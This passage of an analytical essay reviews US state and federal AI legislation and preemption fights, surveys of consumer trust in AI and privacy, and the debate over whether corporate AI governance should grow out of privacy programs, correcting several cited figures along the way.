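The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a consumer advocacy group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that Colorado's new AI statute removed important safety and testing requirements. EPIC later joined two other groups in asking for stronger rules.

### Chatbots and frontier models

Colorado's retreat fits a wider pattern. Sentinella and Zweifel-Keegan report that Virginia's governor vetoed a similar but less demanding bill in 2025, and that a broader Connecticut bill passed only the senate. Texas enacted a law that year, but it mostly prohibits specific abuses, such as building AI systems that incite self-harm or generate intimate deepfakes of minors. Under the Texas law, a company that discovers its own violation can avoid prosecution if it follows a recognized risk management framework.

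States remain interested in AI. In *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) cite counts of 86 AI bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, concludes in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that broad frameworks nevertheless lost ground in 2026, when legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills of all kinds.

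Early in the 2026 session, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted more than 60 chatbot bills in 30 states. Most would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human, and others would add protections for children or people in a mental health crisis. A profiling opt-out is of little use against the harms these bills address, because a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot may not have been the subject of any decision about a loan, a job or an apartment.

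Laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, are even further from privacy law. California's law addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than fifty people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. These need not involve personal data. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois therefore rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports from developers.

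Automated decisions remain the main area where privacy and AI laws overlap. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found twelve bills in eight states that would let people appeal such decisions to a human, though no bill with that version of the right had passed yet. Colorado enacted its right to human review a few months later. California legislators passed a bill that would prohibit employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* in mid-September that no other state had such a ban and that the governor had not yet decided on the bill.

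### Federal preemption

Congress could displace much of this state law. Fazlioglu's 2025 report compares the failed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws with earlier disputes over preemption in two federal privacy bills, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act and the American Privacy Rights Act. The House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium on May 22, 2025, not in June, as she writes, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1. She also dates the first privacy bill to 2023, but it is from June 2022.

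Her comparison is sound in that all three proposals would have stopped states from applying some of their own rules. But the moratorium offered no federal AI rules in place of the state ones, whereas the privacy bills would have given people national rights in exchange. California's privacy agency still formally opposed one of those bills, the American Privacy Rights Act. The moratorium also covered automated decision-making, so it might have affected rules like California's as well as laws written specifically for AI.

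The moratorium's supporters tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump issued an executive order in December. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the order set up a task force to challenge state laws, threatened to withhold funding from states that regulate AI, and directed the Federal Trade Commission to pursue preemption through regulation. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described a July proposal that mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state had repealed it.

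EPIC has contested each of these federal moves since December 2025. A 2026 Broadband Breakfast headline summarizes EPIC's position: *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, and companies still had to prepare for the January deadlines in California and Colorado.

A bipartisan proposal from June 2026 would preempt less than the moratorium. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would preempt state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Frontier-model laws would therefore be more exposed to preemption than the profiling opt-outs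 in privacy laws, because the opt-outs govern how companies use software on people. Colorado's law could be harder to classify because it imposes duties on both developers and deployers.

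## Consumer trust and the case for building AI governance on privacy

In a 2024 op-ed for Infosecurity Magazine, *Overcoming the AI Privacy Predicament*, Fazlioglu argued that companies have a commercial reason to protect privacy when they build AI, even where no law requires it.

### The privacy paradox

The op-ed starts with the "privacy paradox," the idea that people say they care about privacy but routinely give their data away. Some commentators conclude that people have only themselves to blame when a company misuses their data. Fazlioglu answers that caring about something one cannot protect is not a paradox. She calls it a predicament, because people usually must either accept a company's terms or do without the product.

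Part of Fazlioglu's evidence is the time it takes to learn what one is consenting to. She cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies of all the websites a person typically visits would take 47 hours a month. An older estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor, which she cites in *Most consumers want data privacy and will act to defend it*, was about 40 minutes a day, or roughly 20 hours a month. Even the lower figure is far more than most people would spend. Reading the policies would also do little good, since customers can rarely negotiate them.

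This reply shows that giving data away doesn't prove indifference, but it doesn't prove that people care, because those who are indifferent and those who have no real choice click the same button. Dave Marsden, the chief sponsor of Virginia's privacy law, thought the public was largely indifferent. Finding out who is right would require seeing what people do when protecting their privacy is reasonably easy.

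When Fazlioglu's 2023 consumer survey asked people about the past year, 85% said they had deleted a phone app, 82% said they had opted out of sharing personal data, and 67% said they had decided against an online purchase because of privacy concerns. But these answers are self-reported, and the privacy paradox is that people's behavior doesn't match what they say, so records of their behavior would be better evidence.

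The rest of the op-ed argues that people's distrust of how companies handle data carries over to AI and makes them slower to adopt AI products. It concludes that companies that want people to use their products should build privacy in from the start.

### Distrust of AI

Fazlioglu's *Privacy and Consumer Trust Report* is based on that 2023 survey of 4,750 people in 19 countries. Its best-known finding is that 68% were concerned about their privacy online. Fazlioglu's summary, *Privacy and Consumer Trust* (2023), shows that only 27% were very concerned, while 41% were somewhat so.

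In the same survey, 57% of respondents agreed that using AI to collect and process personal data poses a significant threat to privacy, while 27% were neutral and 12% disagreed. The question was only about this use of AI, so the answers don't measure how people felt about AI in general.

Fazlioglu writes in the op-ed that trust in data collection is at a historical low, but a single survey can't show a decline. Her study *Consumer Perspectives of Privacy and Artificial Intelligence* (IAPP, 2024) cites a 2019 Ipsos survey in which 80% of people in 24 countries were concerned about online privacy. The 2023 figure was lower, at 68%, but the two surveys covered different sets of countries, so they are poor evidence of a trend in either direction.

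The 2024 study brings together surveys by many other organizations. Fazlioglu sees signs in them of "spillage" from attitudes about privacy to attitudes about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But people who worry about losing their jobs to AI would give the same answer, even if they trusted companies with their data. A January 2024 KPMG study is more relevant because it asked about privacy directly, and 63% of respondents were concerned that generative AI could expose personal data through breaches or misuse.

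Some of the surveys Fazlioglu collected seem to conflict. Forbes Advisor found that 65% of respondents were likely to trust a business that uses AI and 14% were unlikely to. In a Pew survey from May 2023, 70% of Americans who had heard of AI had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly.

The findings probably differ because the questions were different. Someone can trust a bank that uses AI to detect fraud and still doubt that companies in general will use AI responsibly. In the study, Fazlioglu reasonably calls the findings on trust inconclusive. But her op-ed gives only the Pew figure, which makes the evidence look more one-sided than she found it.

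In the op-ed, Fazlioglu also misquotes a Brookings survey, writing that 57% of people expected AI to harm privacy and 34% were unsure. Her study reports that 49% expected less privacy, 5% expected more, 12% expected no effect and 34% didn't know. Those answers add up to 100%, so the 57% can't be right. It may have come from the IAPP's own survey, in which 57% called AI a significant threat. Anyone quoting the Brookings result should use 49% and mention that the survey is from 2018.

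More recent polling shows that the worry is now widespread in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, 3% expected it to become more secure, and only 16% were unsure. In 2024, Fazlioglu estimated that a quarter to a third of consumers were undecided about AI and privacy, and she saw an opportunity for companies to reach them with clearer information. That opportunity may now be smaller, though the survey questions differ.

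### Distrust and adoption

Americans' use of AI has grown quickly while distrust has stayed high, which suggests that distrust does not strongly discourage use. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Over the same period, the share who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%. Pew changed the wording of its question about chatbot use, but the share who reported using ChatGPT, measured with the same wording throughout, also rose quickly, from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025.

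The age groups show a similar pattern. According to Gottfried and colleagues, adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those 50 and over.

Chatbot use might still have grown faster if people had trusted companies more. About half of American adults still never use chatbots. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked them about five possible reasons, six in ten said lack of interest was a major one, and concerns about data privacy and accuracy came next. Better privacy might win over some of these people, but many aren't interested in using chatbots.

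Fazlioglu's 2024 study also suggests that the effect depends on the product. The best support for her argument comes from Kanwaldeep Kaur and Giselle Rampersad, who found that people with fewer privacy concerns trusted self-driving vehicles more, and that this trust led to greater adoption. In one study of voice assistants, by contrast, only about 7% of non-users gave privacy as their main reason for not using them. In health care, another study found that most people cared more about quick access to information and clinicians than about privacy.

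The op-ed's argument about adoption also conflicts with its argument about the predicament. If people have little choice but to consent, they will use AI products they distrust, so companies will lose little business. Consumers have more power than the word "predicament" suggests if distrust does drive them away. The two arguments could be true of different products, since a person can easily do without a smart speaker but may have no practical alternative to the software that an employer or a hospital uses.

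Fazlioglu concludes that building trust and privacy into products from the start is the only way to solve the problem. In her survey, 64% of respondents said that clear information about how a company processes their data would increase their trust. But a company can explain its practices clearly without collecting any less data.

Customers also have trouble telling whether a product is well designed. Only 29% of those surveyed said it was easy to understand how well a company protects their personal information. A company that invests in better protection may therefore gain no more trust than a competitor that writes a reassuring notice. Outside certification could help customers tell the difference. According to the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS obtained a privacy-by-design certification for a generative AI customer support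 tool.

Legislation is another solution, because a limit on what companies may collect protects even people who never compare privacy practices. The survey's respondents seem to think the law matters. When asked for the main reason companies protect customers' privacy, 35% chose legal compliance, the most common answer. Building privacy into AI also protects people whether or not it increases sales, which is a good reason to do it regardless of what consumer surveys find.

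### Who governs AI inside organizations

Companies often turn to their privacy teams for AI governance. The IAPP has studied this repeatedly, although Fazlioglu is not credited with the main reports.

Koerner and Frazier's *Privacy and AI Governance Report* drew on interviews with organizations in six industries in North America, Europe and Asia, and on data from 120 privacy leaders at an IAPP retreat in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. More than half of the respondents who were designing AI governance were building it on privacy programs, and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risks.

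Koerner and Frazier also found that organizations that could clearly explain their AI governance tended to describe close collaboration with privacy staff. Privacy staff may improve AI governance, or well-run organizations may be good at both privacy and governance.

LaLonde and Kanthasamy's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* analyzes more than 500 responses from over 50 countries for the IAPP's 2023 study with the accounting firm EY. Sixty percent of respondents said their organization already had a dedicated AI governance function or was likely to create one within a year. According to an IAPP press release (2023), 57% of privacy functions had taken on additional responsibility for AI governance.

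The survey went to IAPP members, so it provides little evidence about companies where engineers govern AI and nobody belongs to a privacy association. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, acknowledged in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance* that surveying privacy professionals for the association's research "introduces a little bias," but said that privacy teams were clearly getting pulled into AI governance.

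The IAPP has a commercial interest in training and certification, which matters for some of the results. In the 2023 survey, 33% cited a lack of professional training and certification as a challenge. LaLonde and Kanthasamy called for AI governance to become a profession and pointed readers to the IAPP's own training and certification. The survey answers may still be accurate, but the problem looked less pressing in the 2024 survey, where 13% named missing training or certification as a challenge and 49% named a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies. The 2025 report based on that survey still includes a testimonial for the IAPP's AI certification from a technology company's head of responsible AI.

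*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) combines a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries with case studies of seven companies. The IAPP published it with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. In the survey, 77% of organizations were working on AI governance. Privacy teams had the main responsibility in 22% of organizations, the same share as legal and compliance teams, and IT had it in 17%. So even in a survey by a privacy association, most organizations had put someone other than the privacy team in charge. Privacy teams more often had a supporting role, and 59% of them had gained some responsibility for AI governance.

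Where the privacy team was in charge of AI governance, 67% of respondents were confident that their organization could comply with the EU's AI Act, compared with 52% overall. This is weak evidence that privacy teams govern AI better. Many respondents may have been judging their own team's work, and they answered in spring 2024, before the act entered into force. It would be better to compare how many harmful systems each kind of team caught before release.

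In the case studies, IBM's approach to AI governance grew out of its privacy program. The company made its chief privacy office responsible for AI and extended the system it already used to track privacy assessments. The office later became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. Boston Consulting Group also uses privacy expertise, but its approach did not grow out of a privacy program. It built a new tool in which specialists in engineering, security, data protection, law and compliance assess each project. Its chief AI ethics officer and a council of senior executives oversee the process.

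### AI governance as an extension of privacy governance

Some privacy professionals go further and argue that AI governance is mostly privacy work. In the IAPP's *Why privacy teams are the missing link in AI governance*, Azelya Tanriverdi, director of data privacy at Fitch Ratings, says that most AI governance work is about deciding who is accountable, why a system needs its data and how it could harm people, all of which privacy staff already do. She accepts that someone also has to understand the technical problems, but says it need not be the privacy team.

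Fazlioglu's own claims are much more limited than Tanriverdi's. In July 2024, she joined Hullen, Roccia and colleagues (2024) in *EU AI Act compliance*, a web conference about how a privacy program can give companies a head start on the act. It covered decision-making, documentation, individual rights, technical and organizational safeguards, and training staff to understand AI.

Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act Compliance Matrix* lists which articles of the act apply to providers, deployers, importers and others, for high-risk systems, AI systems in general and general-purpose models. It makes no argument about privacy programs. An importer can use it to look up its duties, whichever department will carry them out. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act* chart, an amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, so anyone using an older copy of the matrix should check it against the current law.

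Nils Hullen of IBM, one of her fellow panelists, explained the overlap in more detail that November in *Leveraging GDPR compliance* (Hullen, 2024), which compares duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with those under the AI Act. He calls an existing privacy management system the ideal starting point in many cases.

| Existing work under the GDPR | Related work under the AI Act | What a company has to add |
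|---|---|---|
| Inventory of personal data and the applications that use it | Documentation of AI systems | AI models, and systems without personal data |
| Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk uses | Questions specific to AI |
| Reporting data breaches within 72 hours | Reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Different deadlines and a different authority |
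| Human review of certain fully automated decisions | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Systems designed for oversight, and trained staff with authority |

Suppose a bank wants to use AI to score loan applicants. Its data protection assessment would already describe the applicants' data, the purpose of using it and the risks to them. The AI Act allows the bank to base its fundamental rights assessment on that document and add questions about AI. But the bank would also need data scientists to test whether the scores are accurate, which a privacy team usually can't do.

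The main objection to building AI governance on privacy is that some AI risks involve no personal data. AI software that controls the pressure in a city's water pipes could fail dangerously without processing any information about residents. A privacy team's inventory would probably not include it, so an AI governance program based on that inventory could miss it. The catastrophic risks that state frontier-model laws address are also outside a privacy team's usual work.

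The structure of the AI Act supports this objection. Kaminski and Selbst write in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026) that the act is modeled on Europe's product safety rules. People who test medical devices or machinery may have more relevant experience for many of its requirements than people who handle data requests.

Privacy habits can also conflict with good AI governance. Privacy staff learn to collect as little data as possible, but a company can't easily find out whether its hiring software rejects disabled applicants more often unless it knows which applicants are disabled. The EU AI Act lets companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems if other data would not be enough and they protect it well. *The Intersection of Privacy and AI Governance* (IAPP, 2024) acknowledges the broader tension in a diagram that places data minimization on the privacy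 side and wider access to data on the AI side, with impact assessments, risk management and incident response in the overlap.

Defenders of the privacy approach can reply that a starting point doesn't have to cover everything. Troester-Falk makes the most practical version of this argument in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, advising privacy teams to keep the work they know, learn some new skills, pass other tasks to the right department and buy what the organization can't build. For example, a privacy team could require bias testing, but data scientists should choose the methods and run the tests. Security staff should test whether attackers can manipulate a model.

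She also shows that AI can make familiar privacy work harder. When a customer asks a company to delete their data, the privacy team normally has to find and remove every copy. If the company has used the data to train a model, deleting the original file may leave its influence on the model intact. Removing that influence may require retraining the model or using specialized techniques that many vendors don't offer at scale. The privacy team has to know enough to ask what a vendor means by "deletion," but it doesn't have to develop these techniques itself.

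This division of labor answers the objection only if other departments do their share of the work. Troester-Falk writes that in many organizations the teams that should take over the technical work are overloaded or don't exist, so it stays with the privacy team. Privacy teams may not have the capacity for it either. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for a 2026 report and found that the median size of a privacy team had fallen from eight people to five in a year.
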